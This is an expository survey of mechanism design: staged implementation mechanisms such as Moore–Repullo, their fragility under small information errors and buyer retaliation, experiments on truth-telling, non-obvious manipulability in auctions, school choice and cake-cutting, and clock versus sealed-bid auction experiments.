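We can solve the game from the last move back. At the last move, the buyer has already paid his fine, so it doesn't affect his choice. Buying gives him his value minus 6, and refusing gives him half his value, so he buys if the good is worth more than 12 to him. The offer therefore tests his announcement, because a buyer with a value of 14 accepts it and one with a value of 10 refuses.

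If the value is 14, the seller expects the buyer to accept, so she challenges because she would get 15 instead of 10. If the value is 10, a challenge would cost her 4, so she lets the announcement stand. A buyer with a value of 14 therefore expects −1 from lying and 0 from telling the truth. A buyer with a value of 10 also gets 0 from the truth, and would lose 4 by announcing 14. In the only subgame-perfect equilibrium, both types of buyer tell the truth.

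The seller's challenge makes the lie unprofitable, since an unchallenged lie earns the buyer 4. Honesty is his better choice only if he is more than 80 per cent sure that she will challenge. She challenges a lie only if she thinks he will buy at 6 with a probability above 12/17, or about 71 per cent.

The game also has a Nash equilibrium in which the buyer always announces 10 and plans to refuse the offer of 6, and the seller never challenges. But when the value is 14, the buyer's threat to refuse is not credible, because once he has paid the fine, buying is worth 8 to him and refusing only 7.

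### Why the revelation principle survives

This does not contradict the revelation principle for dominant strategies, because honesty is not dominant in this tree. Against a seller who never challenges, a buyer with a value of 14 does better by lying. Honesty is also not an ex post equilibrium in the earlier sense, where each agent's plan depends only on her own type, because the seller's plan depends on the buyer's value. In the direct mechanism, a buyer with a value of 14 who reports 10 gets the outcome meant for a value of 10. In the tree, he can copy every move of a buyer with a value of 10, but the seller knows his true value and responds differently.

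The principle would apply to equilibria like this one if we counted everything an agent knows as part of her type, but Moore and Repullo point out that it would then rule out almost nothing. Suppose the buyer and the seller both report the value, and the contract penalizes both if their reports differ. Honest reports are then an equilibrium. Any other matching reports are also an equilibrium, such as both reporting 10 when the value is 14, so the hard part with informed agents is removing the unwanted equilibria.

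A one-shot game cannot always do this. Eric Maskin showed that if every Nash equilibrium of a one-shot game leads to the rule's outcome, the rule must satisfy a condition known as Maskin monotonicity. Under this condition, if the rule picks an outcome for one type profile, and that outcome does not fall in anyone's ranking when types change, the rule must still pick it. This is necessary because the old equilibrium remains an equilibrium when no deviation has become more attractive. Our price rule violates the condition. When the buyer's value rises from 10 to 14, trading at 10 does not fall in either side's ranking, yet the rule changes the price to 14. Adding stages helps because an unwanted Nash equilibrium may depend on an empty threat.

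### The general mechanism

Moore and Repullo's mechanism works for two agents who choose a decision and can pay each other. Agent 1's utility is v_1(d, θ_1) − t for a decision d and a payment t. The first phase concerns her type:

1. Agent 1 announces a type θ′_1.
2. Agent 2 either agrees, which ends the phase, or challenges by naming a different type θ″_1.
3. After a challenge, agent 1 pays a fine Δ and chooses between a decision x at a price t_x and a decision y at a price t_y. If she chooses y, the challenge has succeeded and agent 2 earns a reward of Δ. If she chooses x, agent 2 pays a fine of Δ. Either choice ends the game.

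The organiser picks the two options so that the announced type prefers x and the type named in the challenge prefers y:

v_1(x, θ′_1) − t_x > v_1(y, θ′_1) − t_y, and
v_1(y, θ″_1) − t_y > v_1(x, θ″_1) − t_x.

In the example, x stands for refusing the offer and y for buying at 6. If agent 2 agrees, the agents switch roles for a second phase, which deals with agent 2's type. If nobody challenges in that phase either, the organiser carries out f for the announced types.

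The fine has to exceed anything an agent could gain from f by lying, which is possible if utilities are bounded. An agent who told the truth also pays the fine if someone challenges her. In theory, this is harmless because a false challenge would cost the challenger Δ.

With more than two agents, each agent's type needs to be known by only one other person. Moore and Repullo also prove that three or more agents can implement any rule under mild conditions if there is a divisible private good such as money, and that three stages suffice. Two agents can also implement any rule if the organiser can impose an outcome bad enough for both. The trees in these general proofs are far less natural. For instance, agents announce whole numbers simultaneously, and whoever announces the highest may get to choose the outcome. Moore and Repullo offer these trees to show "what is possible, not what is realistic".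 Vartiainen's *Subgame perfect implementation* (2007) later gave the exact conditions for three or more agents.

### When the seller is slightly unsure

The seller's threat to challenge depends on her certainty about the buyer's value. Aghion, Fudenberg and colleagues let each side see a high or low signal that is occasionally wrong. In their first example, the buyer's signal is much more reliable than the seller's. If the seller's signal is wrong about once in 100 cases, the buyer's is wrong about once in 10,000.

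Suppose the seller expects the buyer to be honest, and she has seen a high signal but he announces 10. She concludes that he saw a low signal, and if the two values were equally likely to begin with, the odds are now 200 to 1 that her signal is the mistaken one. A buyer with a value of 10 would refuse the test offer, so she doesn't challenge. But then a buyer with a high signal can announce 10 and gain almost 4. Honesty is therefore not an equilibrium, because a seller who trusts the buyer stops relying on her own signal. Even if the players can randomise, there are no equilibria in which the buyer's false announcements and the seller's mistakes about when to challenge both become rare as the signal errors shrink to nothing.

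With such a trusting seller, the tree works like the direct mechanism, where nobody checks the buyer's report. Aghion and colleagues turn this into a theorem about Moore and Repullo's two-agent mechanism. If the rule is not strategy-proof, some arbitrarily small errors leave no pure-strategy equilibrium in which both agents announce their own types truthfully, so the later moves no longer remove the need for strategy-proofness.

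Small errors can also bring back the unwanted equilibrium, in which the buyer always announces 10 and the seller never challenges. Suppose now that when the signals differ, the low one is usually right. If the seller challenged, a buyer with a high signal could conclude that she had seen a low one and that the value was probably 10. He would then refuse the offer of 6, so a seller who expects this is right not to challenge. His threat to refuse, which was empty when he knew for certain that the value was 14, becomes credible because even slight doubt lets him treat an unexpected challenge as evidence of a lower value.

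Aghion and colleagues extend this result to every finite tree in which agents see all earlier moves. If the tree implements a rule that is not Maskin monotonic, some arbitrarily small errors create a sequential equilibrium with a wrong outcome. They take this as support for solving the contracting problem in an older way, by deciding who owns the asset. An owner who can use the good elsewhere has a fallback even if no one tells the truth about its value.

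The theorem requires only that some pattern of errors undermines the mechanism, and some patterns are more plausible than others. *Robustness of subgame perfect implementation* (2016), a Bank of England working paper, argues that people typically know their own preferences better than anyone else does, and considers only errors consistent with this. This restriction would remove the bad equilibrium just described, since a buyer with a high signal would trust it and accept the offer of 6. It would not make honesty an equilibrium in the first example, where the buyer already has the better signal.

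Sandeep Baliga studied staged mechanisms under incomplete information in 1999. Staging can achieve less when agents are substantially uncertain about each other. By the revelation principle for Bayesian equilibrium, if a staged mechanism implements a rule, honest reporting must already be an equilibrium of that rule's direct mechanism. Later moves can still help eliminate other equilibria.

### Buyers who expect the truth to be punished

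Aghion, Fehr and colleagues (2018), in *The Role of Bounded Rationality and Imperfect Information in Subgame Perfect Implementation*, tested a three-stage mechanism with 348 students in Melbourne. Its tree was chosen to need only two steps of backward reasoning, because earlier experiments had shown that people manage only a few. Each participant played 20 rounds as a buyer or a seller, ten of them with perfect information. The good was worth 70 or 20 to the buyer, who announced one of these values. If the seller did not challenge the announcement, the price was half the announced value. The seller could challenge either announcement, unlike in the previous example. A challenged buyer paid a fine of 25 and received an offer to buy the good at 75 if he had announced 70, or at 25 if he had announced 20. If he refused, the seller also paid 25 and nobody got the good.

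With the best choice at the last move, a buyer with a value of 70 earns:

| | Seller accepts | Seller challenges |
|---|---|---|
| He announces 70 | 35 | −25 |
| He announces 20 | 60 | 20 |

The later stages worked almost as the theory predicts. Sellers challenged 93.4 per cent of lies and only 4.1 per cent of truthful announcements of 70. Buyers accepted the offer more than 90 per cent of the time after lying and never after telling the truth. Even so, buyers with a value of 70 lied 30.8 per cent of the time, and about a quarter of them were still lying in the last four rounds.

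The table suggests why. Even a buyer who is sure that the seller will catch every lie should lie if he thinks that she challenges the truth more than a quarter of the time. In a follow-up with 90 people, Aghion, Fehr and colleagues paid buyers for accurate estimates:

| Chance of a challenge | Actual | Buyers' average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| After an honest 70 | 9.1% | 30.4% |
| After a false 20 | 85.0% | 58.7% |

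At the actual challenge rates, a buyer earns 29.5 on average by telling the truth and 26 by lying. At the estimated rates, the buyer earns 16.8 by telling the truth and 36.5 by lying. Most buyers who told the truth also held beliefs under which lying would have earned them more, so much of the honesty in the experiment seems to have come from a dislike of lying. Buyers who always lied never found out how rarely sellers challenge truthful reports.

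To check this explanation, the experimenters ran further sessions in which sellers could not challenge an announcement of 70. When people played this version with perfect information in the second half of a session, buyers lied in only 7.1 per cent of their announcements at a value of 70. This remedy is available when only one side has a type to report, as here, but the full mechanism may be necessary when both sides do.

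In the other ten rounds of the main experiment, lying rose to 45.9 per cent when the signals were wrong 5 per cent of the time, and to 52.2 per cent when they were wrong 10 per cent of the time. In another set of sessions, a 1 per cent error rate produced about as many lies as the 5 per cent rate did.

Both sides' signals were equally reliable, which creates a different problem from the one in the first example. If everyone is honest, a buyer who saw a low signal and then faces a challenge infers that the seller saw a high one. He now expects the good to be worth 45 on average, so he accepts the offer at 25. A seller therefore gains by challenging even when she also saw a low signal. Such false challenges rose from 4.8 per cent of cases with perfect information to 20.7 per cent when signals were wrong 5 per cent of the time.

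The increase in buyers' lies is harder to attribute to the signals alone. If players care only about money, buyers are still honest in the equilibrium that Aghion, Fehr and colleagues consider most plausible. Their model produces lies in equilibrium when they add a willingness to retaliate against sellers who challenge. They also report an objection from Maskin, who suggested that parties who write their own contract would discuss how to play it, which might ease some of the buyers' fears.

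### Retaliation against justified challenges

A buyer caught lying may refuse the test offer out of anger. In the experiments in *Behavioral Constraints on the Design of Subgame-Perfect Implementation Mechanisms*, Fehr, Powell and Wilkening (2021) found that the large fines provoke such retaliation even when the challenge is justified. Aghion, Fehr and colleagues report estimates, based on an earlier version of these data, that imply buyers would give up between 17 and 46 cents to destroy a dollar of the seller's money.

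That is enough to make the mechanism fail in the Hart and Moore example. When the value is 14, refusing the offer of 6 costs the buyer 1 and the seller 17, so the buyer gives up about 6 cents for each dollar the seller loses. A seller who expects him to refuse will not challenge, so the buyer can lie safely. In the Melbourne experiment, refusing after a lie cost the buyer 45 and the seller 75, or 60 cents for each dollar the seller lost. Aghion, Fehr and colleagues chose these numbers to make retaliation unlikely, so their buyers' readiness to accept does not show that people would accept in general.

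In *Online Appendix for Behavioral Constraints on the Design of Subgame-Perfect Implementation Mechanisms* (2021), Fehr, Powell and Wilkening give a formula for mechanisms of the Melbourne kind. Let v be the buyer's value, p the price in the test offer, and F_B and F_S the two fines. A buyer who has lied refuses the offer if he is willing to pay more than

(v − p) / (p + F_B + F_S)

to take one unit of money from the seller. Larger fines lower this threshold, because they give him more to destroy at the same cost. In Moore and Repullo's theory the organiser can always raise the fines to deter lies, but with vengeful buyers this may deter the challenges instead. For every mechanism of this kind whose price varies with the value, the appendix shows that some distribution of retaliatory tastes, the same for buyers and sellers, makes some buyers lie in every equilibrium.

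Fehr and colleagues therefore built a mechanism that uses the same emotion in the seller. It is designed to make her feel wronged exactly when she ought to challenge, so that she challenges a lie even if she expects the buyer to retaliate. In their experiments, it achieved high rates of truth-telling and efficient trade.

### Reporting before hearing the other side

Chen, Holden and colleagues (2023), in *Getting Dynamic Implementation to Work*, respond to these failures with a two-stage design, the simultaneous report mechanism. Because the buyer and seller report at the same time, the seller cannot disregard her own signal in response to the buyer's announcement. A buyer with a high signal must then expect that the seller has probably seen a high signal too and will report it, whatever he says.

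Chen and colleagues' mechanisms can implement any rule when agents know each other's types, and they require less agreement in agents' expectations than subgame-perfect equilibrium does. They rely on initial rationalizability, which assumes that agents choose sensibly at every move and start out believing that the others will too, but allows them to believe anything after a surprise. Chen and colleagues prove that the mechanisms still work when agents have a little private information. Since the 2012 theorem covers every finite tree of the usual kind, this result must depend on some limit to what agents may be unsure about, for example that each knows her own preferences.

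In experiments by Chen and colleagues, a simultaneous report mechanism induced truth-telling with both complete and incomplete information. It did better than several earlier proposals on honesty and efficiency, and it led both sides of a contract to invest efficiently before trading. Participants were willing to use the mechanism when given the choice.

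## Manipulations that an agent can easily spot

An organiser who wants to use a manipulable rule, but does not trust challenges and fines to keep people honest, can instead consider how likely anyone is to notice that they could gain by lying. In autumn 2009, after collecting rankings of selective high schools from about 14,000 applicants, Chicago's school officials abandoned their assignment mechanism and asked for new rankings under another one. They worried that children with high scores were losing places merely because of the order in which they had listed the schools. Pathak and Sönmez (2011) point out that the new mechanism was also manipulable, though less so than the old one by their measure, which compares the type profiles at which somebody could gain by lying.

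Such a comparison doesn't show whether a family would recognise an opportunity to manipulate. *Obvious manipulations* (Troyan and Morrill, 2020) therefore singles out the lies that are easy to find.

### Best case against best case

A lie is an obvious manipulation if it improves either the best outcome an agent could get or the worst. A direct mechanism is not obviously manipulable, or NOM, if

max u_i(f(θ_i, θ_−i), θ_i) ≥ max u_i(f(θ′_i, θ_−i), θ_i) and
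min u_i(f(θ_i, θ_−i), θ_i) ≥ min u_i(f(θ′_i, θ_−i), θ_i)

for every agent i, every true type θ_i and every false report θ′_i. Each maximum and minimum runs over all possible reports θ_−i by the others, so the two sides of an inequality may refer to different reports.

In a sealed first-price auction, a bidder who values the item at 10 and bids 10 earns 0 whether she wins or loses. If she bids 6, she earns 4 when she wins and 0 when she loses. Bidding 6 has the same worst case as bidding 10 but a better best case, so the auction is obviously manipulable.

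Every strategy-proof rule is NOM, because truth-telling does at least as well as any lie whatever the other agents report. The best outcome from truth-telling is therefore at least as good as the best outcome from a lie, and the same holds for the worst outcomes. NOM is thus weaker than strategy-proofness. Obvious dominance is stronger, because it requires the worst outcome from truth-telling to be at least as good as the best outcome from a lie.

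Troyan and Morrill justify the definition with an agent like Li's, who knows which outcomes each of her reports might lead to but not when each occurs. They prove that she can recognise a manipulation as profitable exactly when it is obvious. If a lie can give her 4 and the truth never gives her more than 0, then in any mechanism with these possible outcomes, there are reports by the other agents for which the lie gives her 4 and the truth at most 0. If the lie improves neither her best nor her worst possible outcome, there is a mechanism with the same possible outcomes in which the lie never gives her more than the truth. This mechanism pairs each good outcome of the lie with the truth's best outcome, and each bad outcome of the truth with the lie's worst. Doi, Ikeda and Nakamura (2026), in *Obvious Group Manipulations and Top Trading Cycles*, extend this proof to groups that lie together.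 The proof requires the other agents to have enough possible types for all these pairings.

### Two ways to assign school places

Under the Boston mechanism, each school first considers only the students who ranked it first. It permanently admits them in order of priority until it is full. Students who ranked it second then compete for any places left, and so on.

Suppose schools a, b and c have one place each. Mia likes a best, then b, then c, and has the highest priority at b. If she ranks the schools honestly, a may reject her and b may already have admitted someone who ranked it first, which leaves her with c. If she ranks b first, she is certain to get it. The lie improves her worst case from c to b, so it is an obvious manipulation.

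In school-proposing deferred acceptance, schools offer places in order of priority. Each student holds on to the best offer so far and rejects the others, and a rejected school makes its offer to the next student on its list. Suppose there are two students, Mia and Noah, and two schools with one place each. School a gives priority to Noah and school b to Mia, but Mia prefers a and Noah prefers b. If both are honest, each gets one offer and accepts it, so Mia goes to b. If Mia claims that only a is acceptable to her, she turns b down. School b then makes its offer to Noah, who gives up his place at a, and school a offers that place to Mia.

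This lie is profitable, but Mia needs to know what Noah wants. If he prefers a, he keeps his place there and she ends up with no school, whereas the worst she can get by being honest is b. The lie does not improve her best case, because she can also get into a by being honest if Noah does not want it.

Troyan (2022), in *Non-Obvious Manipulability of the Rank-Minimizing Mechanism*, reports that this version of deferred acceptance passes the test in general, but the Boston mechanism fails it. Among auctions of several identical items, pay-as-bid auctions, in which winners pay their own bids, are obviously manipulable, but uniform-price auctions, in which all winners pay the highest losing bid, are not.

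Field evidence fits this division. *Non-Obvious Manipulability for Single-Parameter Agents and Bilateral Trade* (Archbold, de Keijzer and Ventre, 2022) cites studies that found misreporting under the Boston mechanism and bids below value in pay-as-bid auctions, but little sign of manipulation in uniform-price auctions. Observations like these also motivated the definition, so they do not test it independently.

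### The test at every question

In a game tree, an agent may learn about the others' types before she answers. Archbold and colleagues therefore apply the test at every history h where an agent moves. The two inequalities stay the same, but θ_i and θ′_i must be consistent with her earlier answers, and the maxima and minima run only over the others' types still possible at h. In their trees, an agent always knows which history she has reached.

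In cake-cutting, a person's preferences over all possible pieces can be too complicated to write down, so procedures ask questions such as where to cut the cake so that both parts are worth the same. *Obvious Manipulations in Cake-Cutting* (Ortega and Segal-Halevi, 2019) extends non-obvious manipulability (NOM) to such procedures. It finds that a procedure can satisfy NOM and give each of n people a piece worth at least 1/n of the cake to them, which no strategy-proof procedure can do.

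Suppose Eve and Finn are each asked to secretly mark the point that divides a cake into two parts they consider equally good. The person whose mark is further left gets everything to the left of that mark, and the other gets the rest. Eve values every part of the cake equally and the whole at 100, so her honest mark is at 50. If she marks honestly, she gets at least 50, and nearly 100 if Finn's mark is close to the left end. If she marks 60, she could get just over 40, and if she marks 40, she could get 40. No lie improves her worst or best possible outcome. But she would gain by marking 79 if she knew that Finn's mark was at 80.

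In the moving-knife version, a knife moves slowly from left to right, and whoever calls "stop" first gets the left part. Honest people get the same pieces as in the questionnaire version. But if the knife reaches Eve's mark at 50 and Finn has not called, Eve learns that his mark is not to the left of hers. Calling now gives her exactly 50, while waiting could give her almost everything, so waiting is an obvious manipulation, whereas the questionnaire version has none.

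If the last agent to move has heard everyone else's full report, only one list θ_−i is still possible. The best and worst cases are then the same, so both inequalities become the ordinary requirement that she cannot gain by lying at that profile. Strategy-proof rules therefore pass in every tree, but every manipulable rule fails in some tree, because the organiser can question a potential manipulator last and show her all the other reports.

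Demoor, Jané-Ballarín and colleagues (2026), in *Non-obvious Manipulability with Groups in Shapley–Scarf Housing Markets*, study what happens when an agent knows only some of the other reports. In one of their examples, three agents own a house each. Agents 1 and 2 first trade with each other by top trading cycles, and then all three trade with the houses they hold. Their preferences are:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
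|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | House 3 | House 2 | House 1 |
| Agent 2 | House 3 | House 1 | House 2 |
| Agent 3 | House 2 | House 1 | House 3 |

If everyone is honest, agents 1 and 2 swap houses, and agent 1 then trades house 2 to agent 3 for house 3. Agent 2 ends up with house 1. If she claims to prefer her own house to house 1, the first swap does not happen, and she can trade house 2 for house 3 herself.

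This rule is NOM when run as a questionnaire. If agent 2 hears only agent 1's ranking, her lie is still not an obvious manipulation, because honesty guarantees her house 1 and may get her house 3, while the lie could leave her with house 2. But once she has heard both rankings, the lie is an obvious manipulation, because she knows that honesty gives her house 1 and the lie gives her house 3.

Information affects NOM differently from dominance. In Ann's second-price auction, Ben could make honesty no longer dominant by reacting to her bid, but the auction would still satisfy NOM. If Ann values the item at 6 and bids 6, she earns 6 at best and 0 at worst, and no other bid improves either figure, however Ben reacts. Information that the agent herself receives before she answers can make NOM fail, whereas under obvious dominance, letting an agent see more can only help.

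### Switching from one lie to another

An agent who answers several questions may switch between types instead of following a consistent strategy, which imitates one type throughout. Switching does not improve her best case, because imitating a single type can also lead to any end point she could reach by switching.

Archbold and colleagues state that similar reasoning covers worst cases. Their formula for inconsistent strategies needs care because it includes the agent's own later answers among the things that can go wrong. Suppose honesty throughout gives her 5, a lie at the first question gives her 3, and an honest first answer followed by a lie gives her 0. Honesty throughout is best, but the formula assigns her honest first answer a worst case of 0. Their main results depend on the consistent version, which avoids this problem.

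### Finding payments that pass the test

Some allocation rules cannot be made NOM by any choice of payments. Suppose an agent values an item at either 1 or 3, and the rule always gives it to her if she reports 1 and never if she reports 3. Let p be her payment with the item and q her payment without it. If her value is 1, she reports it honestly only if 1 − p ≥ −q, so p − q can be at most 1. If her value is 3, she reports it honestly only if −q ≥ 3 − p, so p − q must be at least 3. No payments satisfy both conditions.

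Archbold and colleagues turn this reasoning into a general condition. Each requirement compares an agent's utility at two type profiles, x and y, for one true type. They draw it as an arrow from x to y whose length is her value for the outcome at x minus her value for the outcome at y, before payments. Adding the requirements around a closed loop cancels the payments, so the loop's total length cannot be negative. The loop in the example has length 1 − 3 = −2. Conversely, if no loop is negative, the organiser can use the shortest distances along the arrows as payments.

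Payments also help determine which profile is an agent's best or worst case. The organiser therefore first chooses which profiles should be the best or worst cases, then adds requirements to ensure that they are. A rule in a given tree can pass the best-case test exactly when, for every agent, some such choice leaves no negative loop. The worst-case test has an analogous condition, but payments that pass one test need not pass the other.

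The two tests can require very different subsidies, as trade between a buyer and a seller shows. Suppose the item should change hands whenever the buyer values it more than it costs the seller, and that nobody should lose by taking part. If the buyer pays her reported value and the seller receives his reported cost, honesty always gives each of them a payoff of 0. A lie cannot improve the worst case, since the trade might fall through, so the worst-case test can be passed without a subsidy. Archbold and colleagues prove that no mechanism meeting these conditions can pass the best-case test if there is any fixed limit on the ratio of what the seller receives to what the buyer pays.

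The loop condition becomes simpler when an agent's type is a single number and she values an outcome at that number times the amount she receives. A rule is then overlapping if, at every question, one can pick for each of her types an amount that type might receive, so that higher types never get less than lower ones. Strategy-proofness requires that the amount not fall as her type rises for every fixed list of the others' reports, whereas here the amounts may come from different lists. If she could either win or lose an item after any report, one can pick winning for every type. Any such rule that gives the item away for free passes both tests, because every report has the same best case and the same worst case.

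### Whether a tree can do better than a questionnaire

Archbold and colleagues prove that, for agents whose type is a single number, a rule is overlapping in some tree exactly when it is overlapping in the direct mechanism. If the organiser moves a question closer to the root, the other agents have revealed less when it is asked, so each type can still receive every amount it could have received at the later question. Suitable amounts therefore remain available, and the organiser can keep moving an agent's questions earlier until she reports her whole type at the start. So a version of the revelation principle holds for NOM in this setting.

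They prove the same for two agents if one has only two possible types, of any kind. A single informative answer from that agent reveals her type completely, so a tree has little to disclose gradually. They leave the question open for other domains, such as auctions in which bidders have separate values for several items. *The Effectiveness of Golden Tickets and Wooden Spoons for Budget-Feasible Mechanisms* (De Keijzer, Schäfer and colleagues, 2025) and *Obvious group manipulations in voting* (Arribillaga, Bonifacio and Fioravanti, 2026) review later work on NOM but cite no answer to this question.

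For the consistent version of the test, however, whenever a tree passes, the direct mechanism with the same outcomes and payments passes too, on every domain. Given a true type and a lie, each list of the others' types either leads to a history where the two first call for different answers, or gives the same outcome under both. The lists therefore fall into one group for each such history, plus a group where the lie changes nothing. If honesty's best case is at least as good as the lie's within every group, it is also at least as good overall, as the direct mechanism's test requires, and the same holds for the worst case.

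### How much the test rules out

Troyan argues that best and worst cases are likely to stand out to people, and Ortega and Segal-Halevi note that comparing them requires no beliefs about how others will act. But an agent who looks only at these cases ignores how likely they are, and a designer can exploit this. Suppose a first-price auction gives the winner the item for free if all her rivals bid 0. If a bidder values the item at 10, bidding honestly earns her 10 at best and 0 at worst, and bidding 6 improves neither. The auction is now NOM, although she still gains by bidding 6 instead of 10 whenever her highest rival bids 5.

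Archbold, de Keijzer and Ventre (2024), in *Willy Wonka Mechanisms*, design auctions on this principle. A bidder's golden ticket is a set of reports that gives her the item for free, and her wooden spoon is a set of reports that makes her lose. An auction that guarantees some fraction of the highest possible total value, both as welfare and as revenue, has no easily spotted manipulations exactly when every bidder has a golden ticket and a wooden spoon for every value. If several bidders can win at once, one golden ticket costs the seller little, and winners otherwise pay their own bids. Bidders would probably not stay honest in such an auction for long.

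De Keijzer and colleagues apply the same idea to an organiser who hires people on a fixed budget. Deterministic strategy-proof mechanisms cannot guarantee more than about 41 per cent of the best achievable value, but a NOM mechanism can guarantee 50 per cent. The researchers "neither endorse nor reject" NOM as the right standard for imperfectly rational agents.

In housing markets, non-obvious manipulability (NOM) excludes almost nothing. Doi and colleagues show that a rule satisfies NOM whenever it never gives agents a house they like less than their own and never leaves two agents who would both gain by swapping. Top trading cycles is the only one of these rules that also gives groups no obvious manipulations.

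NOM is more restrictive in other settings. Arribillaga and Bonifacio (2025), in *Non-obvious manipulability in division problems with general preferences*, consider two people dividing a fixed amount of a good. Each has a favourite amount but may rank the other amounts in any way. If a rule is efficient and NOM, and a person's share does not change when they report a different ranking with the same favourite, then one of the two always gets their favourite amount.

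According to Archbold and colleagues, Haris Aziz and Alexander Lam found in 2021 that whether a voting rule is NOM can depend on the number of candidates relative to voters. Suppose each voter vetoes one of four candidates, the candidate with the fewest vetoes wins, and ties go to the first in alphabetical order. A voter ranks b first, then c, a and d. With only one other voter, a or b wins if she honestly vetoes d. If she vetoes a instead, b or c wins, so her worst case improves from a to c. With six other voters, vetoing a no longer improves her worst case, because the others can make any candidate win whatever she does.

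Groups of voters have more influence than single voters. Arribillaga and colleagues show that if a rule depends only on each voter's favourite among three or more candidates, some group has an obvious manipulation unless the rule is a dictatorship. When the candidate with the most first choices wins, the smallest group with an obvious manipulation contains half the voters, rounded up.

### How much a cautious liar must know

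Hartman, Segal-Halevi and Tao (2025), in *It's Not All Black and White*, consider risk-avoiding agents. Suppose an agent knows what k of the others will report. A lie is safe if it never leaves her worse off than the truth, whatever the remaining agents report, and profitable if it sometimes leaves her better off. The RAT-degree (risk-avoiding truthfulness degree) of a mechanism is the smallest k for which some agent can have a safe and profitable lie. If no such k exists, the mechanism is strategy-proof and its degree is n, the number of agents.

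| Auction with n bidders | What the winner pays | RAT-degree |
|---|---|---|
| First-price | Her own bid | 0 |
| First-price with a discount | A fixed fraction of her own bid | 1 |
| Average-price | A weighted average of her bid and the second-highest | n − 1 |
| Second-price | The second-highest bid | n |

In a first-price auction, a bidder who values the item at 10 can safely bid 6, because bidding 10 never earns her anything. With a discount of 10 per cent, an honest winner pays 9 and gains 1, so a bid of 6 is risky because she might lose to a bid of 8. But if she knows that one rival will bid 10.5, she can safely bid 11. She then either wins and pays 9.90 or loses, as she would have done by bidding 10. In the average-price auction, if she doesn't know the bid of even one rival, every dishonest bid is either risky or pointless.

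Hartman and colleagues note that neither standard implies the other. In the average-price auction, if the two highest bids count equally toward the price, an agent who values the item at 10 can earn at most 5 by bidding honestly, but can earn 7 by bidding 6. Both payoffs occur when all rivals bid 0. The auction is therefore obviously manipulable, although its RAT-degree is one short of the maximum. Conversely, suppose an agent's payoffs in three possible cases are 0, 1 and 4 if it tells the truth, and 0, 2 and 4 if it lies. The lie is safe and profitable but not obvious.

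The RAT-degree also has limitations. It does not count a lie as safe if the lie gains 100 in almost every case and loses 1 in a single case. It also counts how many reports an agent must know to lie safely, but not how hard they are to learn. In a sealed auction, learning all the other bids may be nearly impossible, but if bidders announce their bids in turn, the last one hears all the others before she bids.

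## What happens when people play one-shot and staged versions

Experimenters test whether staging helps people to be honest by having paid volunteers play the same rule in different game trees. They tell each participant how much money every outcome is worth to her, so they know which actions are honest and how much a lie costs her. They then measure how often people act honestly and how often the group reaches the outcome that the rule prescribes. These measures can differ because many lies don't change the outcome, and a single badly timed mistake can undo a long series of honest choices.

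### Sealed bids and a rising price

John Kagel, Ronald Harstad and Dan Levin began this line of work in 1987. People in their sealed second-price auctions tended to bid more than the prize was worth to them, while people in their clock auctions dropped out when the price was close to their value. Kagel, Harstad and Levin suggested that the sealed format makes it hard to see why overbidding cannot help the bidder. Their comparison was small, with two groups of bidders in each format by Li's count.

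Li therefore repeated it with 144 students at Ohio State University, who bid for money prizes in groups of four. Eighteen groups used sealed bids and eighteen used a clock, for ten rounds each. Nobody won after a tie, so honesty was obviously dominant on the clock. A clock auction ends before the winner shows how long she would have stayed. Li therefore measured how far the second-highest bid was from the second-highest value, which is zero if everyone is honest. The average distances were:

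| | Sealed bids | Clock |
|---|---|---|
| Standard auction, rounds 1–5 | $8.04 | $3.19 |
| Standard auction, rounds 6–10 | $4.99 | $1.77 |
| Unfamiliar auction, rounds 1–5 | $3.99 | $1.83 |
| Unfamiliar auction, rounds 6–10 | $3.69 | $1.29 |

These errors are large compared with the winner's earnings, which would average only about $4 if everyone bid honestly. The unfamiliar auction added a secret mark-up of up to $3. To win, the highest bidder had to beat the second-highest bid by more than the mark-up, and then paid the second-highest bid plus the mark-up. Li included this auction because participants might know rising-price auctions from everyday life, but each group played it only after ten rounds of practice with the standard version of its own format.

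### Taking the clock apart

Li's two auction formats differ in several ways at once. In the clock auction, bidders watch the price rise, decide as it rises, and see how many rivals remain.

Breitmoser and Schweighofer-Kodritsch (2022), whose results are central to the argument of *Recognizing Dominance through Local Improvement*, separated these features. They recruited 340 students in Berlin, with 64 to 72 in each of five formats, and used Li's instructions and random values. Their three new formats lie between the sealed auction and Li's clock:

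| Format | When people bid | What the clock shows | Is honesty obviously dominant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed | Before the result | There is no clock | No |
| Passive clock | Before the clock starts | Price | No |
| Passive clock with departures | Before the clock starts | Price and number of bidders left | No |
| Live clock | While the clock runs | Price | Yes |
| Live clock with departures | While the clock runs | Price and number of bidders left | Yes |

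On a passive clock, the computer takes the sealed bids and plays out the auction while the bidders watch. After the first three rounds, this display closed about half the gap between the sealed auction and Li's clock, measured by the average distance between losing bids and values. Letting people bid while the clock ran closed another 12 per cent, which was not statistically significant, and showing departures on the live clock closed the rest, almost 40 per cent. Zhang reports the same split. But the split depends on the order in which the features are added. Showing departures on the passive clock closed another 25 per cent of the gap, so live bidding accounts for about a quarter when departures are visible in both formats.

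These results are a problem for the view that obvious dominance causes the improvement. A bidder facing a passive clock makes a single decision before she learns anything about the other bids, as in a sealed auction. Honesty is not obviously dominant for her, yet she bids more honestly than in a sealed auction. On a live clock, honesty is obviously dominant whether or not bidders can see others drop out, so obvious dominance cannot explain why showing departures helps. Only the change from a passive to a live clock makes honesty obviously dominant, and without visible departures it made less difference than the other changes did.

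The live clock had a clear advantage at the start. In the first round, bids were 12 to 15 euros away from values in the three sealed formats and 6 to 10 euros away in the two live ones. Over the ten standard rounds, and without visible departures, the live group's bids were on average 2.81 euros closer to their values than the passive group's. But people with a passive clock first see it after their first bid. When Breitmoser and Schweighofer-Kodritsch compared each round of the passive group with the previous round of the live group, the difference fell to 0.71 euros and was no longer significant. So the live clock seems to save people about one round of learning, which matters mainly to sellers whose customers bid only once.

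The passive clock also changed the kind of mistakes people made. In the plain sealed auction, bidders bid too low at first and then learned to bid too high, until about 40 per cent of bids exceeded the bidder's value by more than a euro. In every other format, this share stayed below 20 per cent. Participants in all five formats saw a list of all bids or exit prices after each round, so the passive clock without departures added no information about the result and only presented it price by price.

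Zhang attributes the benefit of the passive clock to local comparisons. Someone who has watched the clock pass her own bid is more likely to ask whether she should have stopped one step earlier or later. Estimates by Breitmoser and Schweighofer-Kodritsch fit this account. In all formats with a clock, people bid as if they were deciding at each price whether to go on. Only in the plain sealed auction did they seem to weigh all possible bids at once. Zhang concedes that participants may instead have learned from watching their bids play out, which would explain the delay of one round equally well.

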